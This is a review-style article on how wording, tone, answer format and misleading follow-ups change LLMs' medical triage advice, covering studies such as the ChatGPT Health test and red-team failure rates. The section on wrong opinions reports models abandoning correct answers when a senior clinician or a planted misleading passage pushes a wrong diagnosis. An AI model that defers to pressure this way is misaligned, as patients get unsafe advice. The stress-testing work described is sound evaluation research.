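Tests that count any change of answer need this even more. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give different answers in about 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Purkayastha and colleagues found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed when they added their openings about race and sex. They compared each answer with a single baseline answer and ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of randomness. Some of the 20.3%, and possibly most of it, is therefore ordinary variation. They also ran each original question ten times, so they have the data to estimate how much.

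Harada has a similar gap because it doesn't report how much the answers to the neutral prompt varied between runs. The temperature was lower (0.2), which should reduce this variation but doesn't remove it. The rewording that caused the most trouble also differed between models. It was a request to be concise for one model, a handoff style for another, and a polite phrase for a third under one set of general instructions. With 20 rewordings to compare, some of these differences may be due to chance.

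Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but the tester then sees only one answer per case and can't tell whether it was much more likely than the alternatives or only slightly more likely.

In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) asked models about guidelines for saving the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. The answers stayed stable over repeated runs close together in time. Telling a model to answer in a professional role changed its errors, sometimes for the worse. Because the repeated answers were stable, this change is much easier to attribute to the prompt.

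### Typos, tone and layout

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues subtracted the models' own variation in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They made nine versions each of 61 questions from simulated cancer patients and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. They made five of the versions with simple rules, which added exclamation marks, extra spaces or typos, or put everything in capitals or lower case. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the other four, which swapped the patient's sex, removed it, or made the patient sound unsure or "colorful".

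GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered every version three times. From each answer, the researchers extracted whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they should have a test, referral or something similar. They then measured how much more often each of these decisions changed across the altered versions than across repeated answers to the original.

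The decision about managing at home was the least stable of the three. Colourful language changed it 12.9 percentage points more often than resampling did, uncertain language 9.8 points, typos 7.0 and capitals 5.4. The other two decisions moved by about 3 points on average.

The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. Colourful language increased switches from seeking care to managing at home by 6.5 points, so patients who sounded more alarmed were more likely to be told they could stay at home. Lower case increased these switches by 5.2 points. Typos made the advice less consistent but didn't clearly push it towards less care (1.0 point, well within the margin of error). Where clinicians' answers were available, wrongly telling patients to manage at home became 4.1 points more common on average. Overall accuracy didn't change, presumably because unnecessary referrals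 became rarer, so a tester who reported only accuracy would have missed these changes.

How far these results apply to real patients depends on how realistic the rewrites are, and some don't read like anything a patient would write. The typo rule inserts random letters, producing "the pastV feWww days" and "somekthing". People usually hit neighbouring keys, drop letters or guess at spellings, and they rarely end a word with a stray capital. For the colourful version, the rewriting model was told to add exclamations such as "good heavens" and "woah". In one example, a cancer patient's question about a rash begins "Oh god". A frightened patient might write that, but the colourful version had the largest effect in the study, and the researchers had the least control over its wording. Gourabathina and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand and say they plan to use natural human variations next.

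In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same models to diagnose about 1,300 cases in four formats, from a written vignette to a conversation. Every change they tried lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Oddly, exclamation marks, capitals and removing the patient's sex all lowered it by nearly the same amount. Something common to all the altered runs may have contributed. A placebo run, in which the tester passes the original text through every step of the rewriting process without altering it, would help check this.

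These models are old now, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found more stability even with much more heavily damaged inputs, though not all of its models are new either. The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model that only classifies text, on inputs with typos, words replaced by homophones, or missing words.

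Performance was stable (a drop of less than 5%) or better in 151 of 270 comparisons. These comparisons count each of the 72 test conditions three or four times, once per scoring method. Performance held up in 40 of the 72 conditions, a similar share. It held up in 15 of 24 conditions with typos, 17 of 24 with sound-alike words and only 8 of 24 with missing words. All four score drops of more than half occurred with missing words.

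One of the three tasks, judging the sentiment of tweets, isn't clinical. On the other two, performance held up in 108 of 162 comparisons, or two thirds.

The altered prompts were often far more garbled than anything a person would type. Joshi and colleagues removed up to half of the words, and their sound-alike rule turned a question about a drug into "How deed voxelotor affect the patient's scleral icterus". The finding that models cope with typos therefore probably applies to ordinary messages too, but failures on the most garbled prompts are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary messages.

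Some of the improvements also came from a weak answer key. One item was a summary of research on gallbladder cancer, which the key classed as a digestive disease. The model classed it as a tumour and was marked wrong. When a perturbation garbled words such as "cancer", the model switched to digestive disease and was marked correct. The original answer was reasonable, and a physician checking the source cases would have removed this item before anyone altered it.

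Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide the best evidence on how everyday wording affects the newest models. They tested six models from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that putting the same facts into a patient's words raised or lowered triage accuracy by about 3 points, depending on how the model had to answer.

### The same cases in front of human readers

It seems harsh to call it a failure when a model changes its advice because a patient sounds unsure, if clinicians do the same. Gourabathina and colleagues used MedPerturb to compare how models and human readers respond to such changes. They turned 200 source cases into 800 texts that varied the patient's sex, the style or the format, and gave them to four models similar to those in the earlier experiment and to 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the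 same case.

The students often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but by a common rule of thumb it is only fair. The kappa among the models was about 0.12 higher. With this much disagreement, a model that changes its advice may be switching between two answers that different doctors would each defend.

The paper concludes that changes of sex and style affect models more than people, but it relies on mutual information, which is a poor measure for this purpose. Mutual information captures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the altered ones, and it also depends on how varied the answers are. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or a referral. A model that answers yes in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.14 bits, while a reader who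 answers yes in half of the cases and changes 20% of the answers scores 0.28. The models' low scores could therefore just mean that they gave nearly everyone the same advice.

Changing the format, by contrast, altered the students' advice but mostly not the models'. One GPT-4 playing a doctor questioned another playing the patient, and GPT-4 then summarised what the patient had said. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often, and tests or referrals 20% less often, than students who read the original vignettes.

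The summaries may have contained fewer facts, though. The simulated doctor stopped asking questions once it was confident, and the summaries left out anything it hadn't asked about. The researchers offer missing information as one possible explanation. If a summary omitted a worrying symptom, the students were right to treat the case as less serious, and the models should have done the same. Checking each summary against a fixed list of facts would have distinguished the effect of the new format from the effect of missing content.

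### Wrong opinions and follow-up messages

Opinions are easier to vary one feature at a time than style is. In *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, for example, a comment comes from a "novice" or an "expert" physician who thinks the answer is "probably A" or is "confident" that it is, which gives four versions that differ by a few words. GPT-4o picked the most believable wrong option for each comment, which makes the test hard.

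Lim and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2024, varying the same two features and the role that the prompt gave the model. Tone had the largest effect, followed by seniority. The commercial models resisted wrong opinions better when told they were a "medical expert AI" than when told they were a "medical assistant AI". A hospital should therefore test with the instructions it will actually use.

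More capable models weren't harder to sway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was swayed more than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Newer models are still more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it is credited to an expert. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* compared prompts that suggested a wrong diagnosis with prompts that credited the same diagnosis to a specialist. The odds that a model would agree were 2.92 times as high when the specialist was mentioned. The models reported about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a dentist couldn't have used their confidence to spot the errors.

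Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, let the model answer before challenging it. They tested five models from 2025 on all 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set. They also included a good control, neutral follow-ups that prompt the model to think again without suggesting an answer. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models after different follow-ups.

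| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Take a moment to review your reasoning | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Identify and remove any assumptions | 69.6% | 91.8% |
| Several colleagues chose a wrong answer | 69.0% | 93.0% |
| A senior clinician believes a wrong answer | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| A passage favouring a wrong answer, as extra context | 29.9% | 49.0% |
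| A passage favouring a wrong answer, as something the user found | 13.5% | 47.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4's score fell about 22 points when the prompt included the colleagues' opinion, but it fell just as much after a neutral message asking the model to remove its assumptions. Much of the apparent effect of the colleagues' opinion may therefore come from being asked again in a certain way. The senior clinician's opinion lowered the score by another 15 points, which is better evidence of deference. Neither opinion affected GPT-4.1's score.

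The passages misled both models. GPT-4.1 wrote them under instructions to support the second most likely answer while staying medically accurate and not contradicting the correct one. The situation is realistic, since people do paste text from the internet into chatbots. But the instructions are hard to follow, because a convincing passage for the second most likely diagnosis can give a careful doctor real grounds for doubt. A physician has to read each passage to know whether the answer key is still correct.

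Manczak and colleagues also reused the seven cues from Schmidgall and colleagues' 2024 study, which had reduced older models' accuracy much more. Placed in the first message, these cues lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by an average of 0.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1%. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, still lost 17.3%. Any reported effect of a wrong opinion should include the model's name and date and the point in the conversation at which the opinion appears.

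### Several changes at once

A rewrite can easily change more than its author intended. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared exam-style prompts with patient-style messages and got better results with the messages. But they had also removed the instructions on how to answer and, in one version, some of the measurements. When they held the facts fixed and changed one thing at a time, patient wording with a free-text answer gave slightly worse results than the original prompt, and they explicitly withdrew their first conclusion.

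Testing each change separately isn't enough to predict their combined effect. In 85% of the combinations that Manczak and colleagues tried, several follow-ups in a row did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

To test two features together, the tester needs four versions of a message, which are the original, one with each feature alone, and one with both. Suppose a model gets 90% of the original messages right, 87% with typos, 86% with fearful wording and 80% with both. If the separate losses of 3 and 4 points simply added up, the model would get 83% right with both, so the combination lowers accuracy by 3 points more than expected. Three features require eight versions, and a physician has to check each one, so it makes sense to test only the combinations that turn up in real messages, such as fear with typos.

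### Exam questions as source cases

Most experiments on wrong opinions use exam questions, many of which aren't about patient care. In one example from Manczak and colleagues, the question is which part of the female reproductive tract has the same kind of lining as the thyroid gland, and the user then tells the model that a senior clinician disagrees with its answer. Purkayastha and colleagues took 80 of their 150 questions from the basic-science part of the licensing exam.

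Including basic science questions can make a model look more robust than it is. In Manczak and colleagues' test, the added passages reduced accuracy more on clinical care questions than on basic science questions for all five models. GPT-4.1 mini lost 51.8% of its accuracy on the clinical questions and 38.3% on the basic science questions.

Exam questions are especially poorly suited to testing the effect of missing information. Lim and colleagues removed one kind of detail at a time from each case. In MedQA, accuracy fell most without the physical examination or the test results. In Medbullets, a set of harder questions, it fell most without the history of the illness. The difference probably reflects where the question writers put the decisive clue. We can learn little from it about patients at home, who seldom have an examination or test results to leave out.

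A model that has to choose a letter also can't ask for the missing fact.

Starting from real messages avoids most of these problems, but someone then has to write the answer key. *The Medium is the Message* uses real questions that members of the public posted on Reddit, and only 60% of them had clinicians' answers of sufficient quality.

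## Choosing the answer format and scoring the answers

A test message can read just like a patient's but end with an instruction no patient would give, such as to reply with a single letter. Testers prefer letter answers because a program can score them without a judge. But having to pick a letter can change a model's advice, and having a judge convert free text into a letter can change the score. On one set of emergency cases, switching from a letter to free text raised under-triage from 21% to 50% with the patient messages unchanged.

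### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers wrote each of 30 clinical scenarios with and without measurements, which gave 60 vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues later rewrote these vignettes as patients' messages.

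Each vignette had 16 variants, which covered every combination of the patient's sex (male or female), the patient's race (Black or white), whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. The prompt mentioned race only for Black patients. The researchers sent each of the 960 prompts once, in a new conversation.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the answer key. Level A means monitoring at home, B means seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C means seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D means going to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level, and the other half were edge cases where either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct.

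The patients are believable, but the prompt around them is much less so. One patient is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The prompt opens by asking what "these results" might mean, even in the half of the vignettes that contain no results. The model must then give an explanation of at most 150 words, one letter from A to D and a confidence score, and it must choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Chang and colleagues' rules would probably class this as a workflow violation.

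### Two diagnoses behind the headline

In the headline result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, with 16 variants each. The vignettes covered two diagnoses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Diagnosis | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, without measurements |
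|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

ChatGPT Health failed to send the patient to the emergency department in 88% of responses for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, so the average of 51.6% is far from both rates. Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling all six diagnoses lowers the failure rate to 17%. Neither average is the true rate across emergencies, because the diagnoses weren't a random sample of the emergencies that people describe to chatbots. The later responses may also have come from a different version of the model.

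The 64 responses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the 16 variants of a vignette share the same clinical facts. If the responses were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 39% and 64%. Two diagnoses are also too few to show much about emergencies in general.

The emergency rate also leaves out many serious cases. In 24 of the 30 edge vignettes, both C and D counted as correct. These vignettes included suspected appendicitis, stomach bleeding and a dangerously high potassium level. ChatGPT Health's responses to them were acceptable 99.5% of the time, but a model that told all these patients to see a doctor within 48 hours would have scored 100%.

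Even the answer key for asthma, which accounts for 28 of the 33 failures, is open to dispute. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which can be an early sign that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Guidelines support the stricter answer of going to the emergency department, but a clinician who reviewed the case for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that this patient had to go.

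### Relatives who play down the symptoms

The relative's reassurance is probably the most realistic change in the test. In edge cases, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its answer to the plain version in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with the reassurance and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it. This difference is too large to attribute to chance.

There is weaker evidence that the reassurance made the advice more dangerous. Of the 40 answers that changed across the two groups, only 21 became less urgent. Only 3 of the 480 responses to edge cases fell below the lower of the two acceptable levels. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, the model under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with the reassurance and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

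A relative's reassurance affected some models but not others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case without measurements to two other models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all eight variants without the reassurance but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the whole benchmark on OpenEvidence, a tool that answers physicians' questions by searching the medical literature, and found that the reassurance had no effect. A hospital can't assume from the ChatGPT Health result that a relative's reassurance wouldn't change its own model's answer in a clear emergency.

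### The referees' objections

Two of the three referees doubted that the prompts resembled what consumers write, according to the published peer-review file. One pointed out that nobody had checked the vignettes against real messages, which the referee expected to be "verbose, descriptive, unstructured". Judging by the usage logs, though, most real messages are short. The same referee noted that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

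Another referee didn't find the prompts "representative of what a real world patient might propose" and suggested letting the model answer in its own words, then sorting the answers into the four levels. The referee also pointed out that so few emergency vignettes were a weak basis for the paper's main claim, and later added that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The researchers agreed with that last point.

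They replied that they had used one template and tested no other wordings. They said they had deliberately required the model to answer with a letter, because this makes scoring reproducible and leaves less room for interpretation. These are advantages, but they don't help if the instruction to answer with a letter changes the model's advice.

The researchers made substantial changes. They added the four textbook emergencies, listed the forced letter as a limitation and described the work as a stress test. They also replaced their original title, *The jagged edge of ChatGPT Health: Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, with one that names only the product and the test.

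### Are clean vignettes a lower bound?

In the same revision, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their vignettes were complete, organised and unambiguous, so the error rates "likely constitute a lower bound" on error in real use. This claim doesn't fit well with calling the work a stress test, since a stress test can't measure how often failures occur in use. They were more cautious in their reply to the referee, where they wrote that the size and direction of any difference would need direct testing.

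The argument depends on real messages differing from the vignettes only in ways that make the model perform worse. Missing facts are the obvious example, but the evidence on whether they hurt performance is mixed.

In the ChatGPT Health data, the model under-triaged 47% of emergencies described without measurements and 56% of those described with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that less information leads to more missed emergencies. All five ketoacidosis failures came from the version with laboratory results. In one, the model wrote that the results fitted "early or mild" ketoacidosis, then noted that the patient was alert, could keep sips of water down and had a stable oxygen level. A patient who leaves out reassuring facts may get more urgent advice.

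Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw this with their own asthma case, which they gave to five models that had to answer by choosing a letter. The models recommended emergency care in 10 of 25 runs when the case was laid out like a form, and in all 25 when it was written as a short message from the patient, without the measurements.

Other results support the lower-bound argument. OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of the emergencies presented without measurements and none of those presented with them. On the original asthma vignettes, the six models in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' second study chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with measurements and in 4 of 12 without them. Whether a missing fact makes the advice worse depends on the fact, the diagnosis and the model.

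Missing measurements did cause many more errors for patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health over-triaged these patients in 95% of responses when measurements were missing and 34% when they were included. This may matter more in practice than the emergency result, because most people who consult a chatbot aren't having an emergency and few have laboratory results to hand.

Real use also differs from the test in ways unrelated to missing facts. People rarely ask for a single-letter answer, they can answer the model's questions, and some of their emergencies are strokes. The under-triage rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than 51.6%.

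### The same vignettes in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies of how the answer format affects scores, and the second reversed the first one's finding. In the first, they tested five models on 17 new scenarios, which language models had generated under a physician's direction. The models answered 63.6% of patient-style messages correctly when they had to follow exam-style instructions and choose a letter, and 70.1% without those instructions. The gain was 6.4 points when calculated from unrounded scores.

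The answer format can strongly affect what a model recommends. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked emergency care in 10 of 75 runs when they had to choose a letter, but recommended it in all 75 when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

For the second study, the researchers reused only the plain variant of each of the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes, with no relative's opinion and no obstacle to care. They gave six models either the original wording or a physician-checked rewrite in a patient's style, and asked for either a letter or free text. Two LLM judges converted each free-text answer to a letter.

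| Wording of the message | Letter: correct | Letter: emergencies under-triaged | Free text: correct | Free text: emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 81.8% | 17% | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | 84.4% | 21% | 78.7% | 50% |

Free-text answers barely changed overall accuracy with the original wording but lowered it by 5.7 points with the patient's wording. The best score came from the oddest combination, a natural message followed by an instruction to reply with exactly one letter and no explanation.

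The emergency rates come from the same four vignettes as before, and the rates for two of these hardly changed between formats. Every model recommended the emergency department for the ketoacidosis patient with laboratory results in every format. The asthma patient without measurements usually got less urgent advice, whatever the format. Most of the difference between 21% and 50% came from the other two vignettes, especially ketoacidosis without laboratory results.

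With the original wording, removing the answer instructions doubled emergency under-triage but changed overall accuracy by about a point, because the four emergency vignettes are a small share of the 60. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the increase in under-triage.

### Advice that falls between two letters

In free text, the models typically told the patient without laboratory results that this looked like ketoacidosis. They advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they usually scored this advice as C. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

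The scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), so advice to be seen within a few hours has to be rounded up or down. In the ketoacidosis case, the models rounded up, while the judges usually rounded down. Every under-triage label for the free-text answers to the rewritten emergencies was a C.

The two judges sometimes assigned the same answer to different triage levels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report six answers to the ketoacidosis case in its original wording, without the answer instructions. One judge counted one of the six as sending the patient to the emergency department, while the other counted five. The under-triage rate for these answers was therefore 83% or 17%, depending on the judge. Across the whole study, the judges disagreed on only 11.5% of answers, but even a low overall rate can leave the under-triage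 rate uncertain if the disagreements fall on emergencies.

Conditional advice was common throughout. A keyword search suggested that 60% of the free-text answers recommended more urgent care depending on something the model didn't know, and that 37% asked the patient a question. These figures are approximate because nobody checked them by hand, but many of the answers were clearly written to start a conversation.

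Scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the models wrote a new answer in each format and may actually have given less urgent advice in free text. A tester could partly separate the two explanations by letting the model answer freely, then asking it in a second message which letter matches its advice. If the model picks D and the judge picks C, the problem is probably the scoring. If both pick C, the advice itself was less urgent.

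A clinician's audit gives some support to the scoring explanation. The clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, including the two from the disputed emergency cases. In a second review of 15 contested answers, the clinician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had advised, but agreed with the answer key in fewer than half of the cases. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but some of what the benchmark counts as model error looks like disagreement between clinicians.

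Free-text answers don't always produce more missed emergencies than multiple-choice answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases with four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies when they chose a letter and 3.8% when they wrote one sentence of advice.

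The wording of the request may explain why free text worked better here. The chatbots had to answer in a single sentence that included the timing of any medical assessment, which left little room for a conditional plan. The messages also contained every relevant fact, so the chatbots had less to ask about. Including all these facts made the messages very unlike ordinary ones, with a median length of 564 words.

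The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the rewritten vignettes to three small open-weight models. Free-text answers raised accuracy by 16.7 points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10 points in a larger model of the same family. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points in the third model, but that drop could be due to chance.

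They also found that the internal signals they had linked to medical content were active while the models read the case in both formats, but inactive when the models chose a letter. The case's urgency could be read from the models' internal state equally well in both formats while they processed the message, but less well when they chose a letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how the models choose an answer, not how they read the case, though unmeasured signals may also differ.

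### What the replication shows about ChatGPT Health

The title of the first version of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' paper blamed triage failures on the format rather than the models' ability. The title of the October 2026 version says "not only model capability", and Fraile Navarro and colleagues now conclude more narrowly that measured accuracy depends on the format, not that the format causes the failures.

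This is the right conclusion for their design, which has several other limits. The two letter prompts weren't identical, since the original called for an explanation and a confidence score while the new one allowed no explanation. Letter answers needed no judge, so errors in judging could affect only the free-text results. Each model saw most prompts twice, which is too few to compare individual models on four emergency cases. The statistical tests treated answers to the same scenario as unrelated.

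Most importantly, the replication didn't test ChatGPT Health. It sent prompts directly to six models from several companies, without the instructions and safeguards that a finished product adds. ChatGPT Health was apparently running on a smaller model, which the Mount Sinai study log lists as GPT-5 mini. ChatGPT Health may simply have been worse at triage than those six models.

Comparing the replication's 17% with the original 51.6% is also misleading, because the replication used only the plain variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four prompts (25%), but four answers are far too few to show whether it did better or worse than the other models.

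### Replies from OpenAI and the Mount Sinai group

OpenAI objected to the original test soon after it came out. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company argued that patients can add context and answer follow-up questions (Medical Economics), and that these questions can change the assessment of risk (Gizmodo).

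The objection is reasonable, since the prompt told the model not to ask questions. But it depends on patients writing back, and in the usage studies described earlier, most users sent only one message. For these users the first reply is the only one they get, so it has to be safe by itself. OpenAI could make its case much stronger by publishing how often ChatGPT Health asks a question, how often users answer, and how good the advice is afterwards.

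Girish Nadkarni, the original study's senior author, defended such tests to Healthcare Brew as a way to find where the tools fail so that developers can add safeguards. That is a good reason to run a stress test, whether or not the 51.6% figure applies to ordinary use.

Nadkarni's group doesn't seem to have replied directly to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, but two members of the original team, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, helped run the benchmark on OpenEvidence, which under-triaged 12.5% of the same emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues argue that health AI needs to be tested in the context where it is deployed, which is close to OpenAI's point. But they kept the original prompts, so their result doesn't show how much the format matters.

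### Practical choices for a new test

The simplest precaution is to send the same message twice, once requiring a letter answer and once allowing free text, and report both results. If the results agree, the format probably doesn't matter much for that model. If they differ, the free-text result is usually closer to what a patient would see, but someone has to read the answers before calling the difference a safety problem. When the product shows users a fixed list of options, the letter format is the realistic one.

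Testers who use lettered answers can also change which letter stands for which advice. In the smallest model that Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tested, reordering the letters raised accuracy to the free-text level, so a fixed order would have made the model look worse at triage than it was.

Asking for a confidence score adds another unrealistic instruction and provides very little information. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots' stated confidence was high in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

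The scale should include the answers that models give. For triage, this means adding a "today" level between the emergency department and 24 to 48 hours, and having physicians decide in advance whether "today" is acceptable for each case. The scale also needs separate categories for answers that give no timing, decline to answer or depend on a missing fact. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tests newer models on respiratory questions, has a category for answers with no explicit recommendation and reports exact and acceptable matches separately. Of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 77.3% matched the reference level exactly and 88.7% were either exact or acceptable matches.

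How a tester counts refusals can decide which tool looks better. Jia, Omar and colleagues report that OpenEvidence got 71.3% of clear cases right, compared with 66.2% for ChatGPT Health. But the OpenEvidence figure leaves out 31 clear-case prompts for which it gave no triage level. If those count as wrong, its accuracy falls to about 67%, nearly the same as ChatGPT Health's. For a patient with a mild symptom, declining to guess may be better than a wrong answer, so it makes sense to report refusals separately.

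Free-text answers need at least two judges, and the tester should report how often they disagree at each level of urgency as well as overall. Running one judge several times isn't a substitute. The judge in the psychiatric test was almost perfectly consistent over three runs (a kappa of 0.988), but it agreed with two human coders only 81.6% of the time. The coders agreed with each other 82.6% of the time, so the judge was about as good as a third human coder, though far less reliable than its consistency suggested.

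Judges also need a rule for scoring conditional advice. One option is to work out which condition applies to the patient. The ketoacidosis vignette without measurements has a matching version that gives a glucose of 320 mg/dL. If the model tells the patient to go to the emergency department when glucose is above 250 mg/dL, a patient who checks will go. The tester can score that answer as D for a patient with a meter and score the rest of the advice for a patient without one.

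Scripted answers let the model ask the patient questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important experiment missing from this area, including from their own work. The tester writes the patient's answers beforehand, so every model gets the same facts and no simulated patient can invent new ones. If the first message from the woman with chest pressure says only "ive got this pressure in my chest, should i see someone", the script could look like this:

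| If the model asks about | The patient answers |
|---|---|
| When it started | "about 40 min ago, i was just sitting down" |
| Sweating | "yes loads" |
| Medicines | "metoprolol, 50 twice a day" |
| Anything else | "not sure" |

A physician should check that the answer key is correct for the first message alone and after each of the patient's answers, because the urgency can change as facts come out. "Not sure" is a safe default reply, but if the scripted patient gives it too often, good questions will look useless. The tester therefore needs to read a few trial conversations and add answers to the questions that models commonly ask. If a model asks three things at once, the patient can answer all three, or only the first, as a hurried person might.

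The tester should score the first reply as well as the final one. Suppose the first reply contains only a question about sweating, the patient answers "yes", and the next reply tells her to call an ambulance. The model has done well in that conversation, but a patient who put the phone down after the first reply would have received no advice. A better first reply would tell her to call an ambulance now if the pressure is still there, and put the questions after that.

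## Reading a red-team failure rate

Two testers can give a model the same prompts, score the answers identically, and report failure rates of 5% and 95%. The lower figure is an average over the prompts people actually send, like a routine error rate. The higher figure is a worst-case error rate, which counts a case as a failure if the model failed on any of several changed prompts. Red teams usually report worst-case rates because their job is to search for failures.

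### Two rates from the same answers

Let q be the share of real prompts that contain a given change, and e the share of correct answers that the change flips. With six kinds of change, and no more than one in any prompt, the share of correct answers lost in use is

q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃ + q₄e₄ + q₅e₅ + q₆e₆

The worst-case error rate ignores q. If the changes cause failures independently of each other, it is

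1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)(1 − e₄)(1 − e₅)(1 − e₆)

Suppose each of the six changes independently flips 40% of correct answers. The chance that an answer stays correct under all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so trying them all produces a failure in about 95% of cases. Now suppose each change occurs alone in 2% of real prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts that the model would otherwise answer correctly, 120 contain one of the changes. The model gets 48 of those wrong, or 4.8% of the 1,000. Its routine error rate also includes any mistakes it makes on prompts without these changes.

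Neither the worst-case rate nor the loss in use determines the other. If the same 40% of cases fail under all six changes, the worst-case rate is 40%. If the failures overlap as little as possible, it is 100%. The loss in use is 4.8% either way. If every real prompt contained one of the six changes, the loss in use would be 40%, but the worst-case rate would still be 95% with independent failures.

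### How 94% of correct answers failed

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, published in a journal in July 2026, has a headline figure close to that 95%. Pan and colleagues changed MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly, and 94% of the answers became incorrect. The plausibility review coded the study as implausible, but the study's tests differ a great deal.

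The 94% failure rate describes a typical model. The appendix lists differences between pairs of models, which are enough to calculate all 16 rates. The rates range from 69% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 100% for three open-weight models. The median is 93.5% and the mean is about 91%, so the figure caption is wrong to call 94% a mean. All 16 models date from June 2025 or earlier.

Pan and colleagues tested each model on 100 questions that it had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to study robustness, because only a correct answer can become wrong. But like any flip rate, the result ignores wrong answers that a change might have corrected. The 100 questions also differed between models. A strong model's set probably included harder questions than a weak model's, which makes their failure rates hard to compare.

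Before making any of their main changes, Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one option could be correct, instead of telling them, as usual, that only one was. Median accuracy on MedQA fell from 86% to 80%, and three models' scores fell by more than 35%. Pan and colleagues appear to have picked the 100 questions under the old instruction and run the rest of the test under the new one. If so, those three models may have lost over a third of their correct answers before any of the main changes were made.

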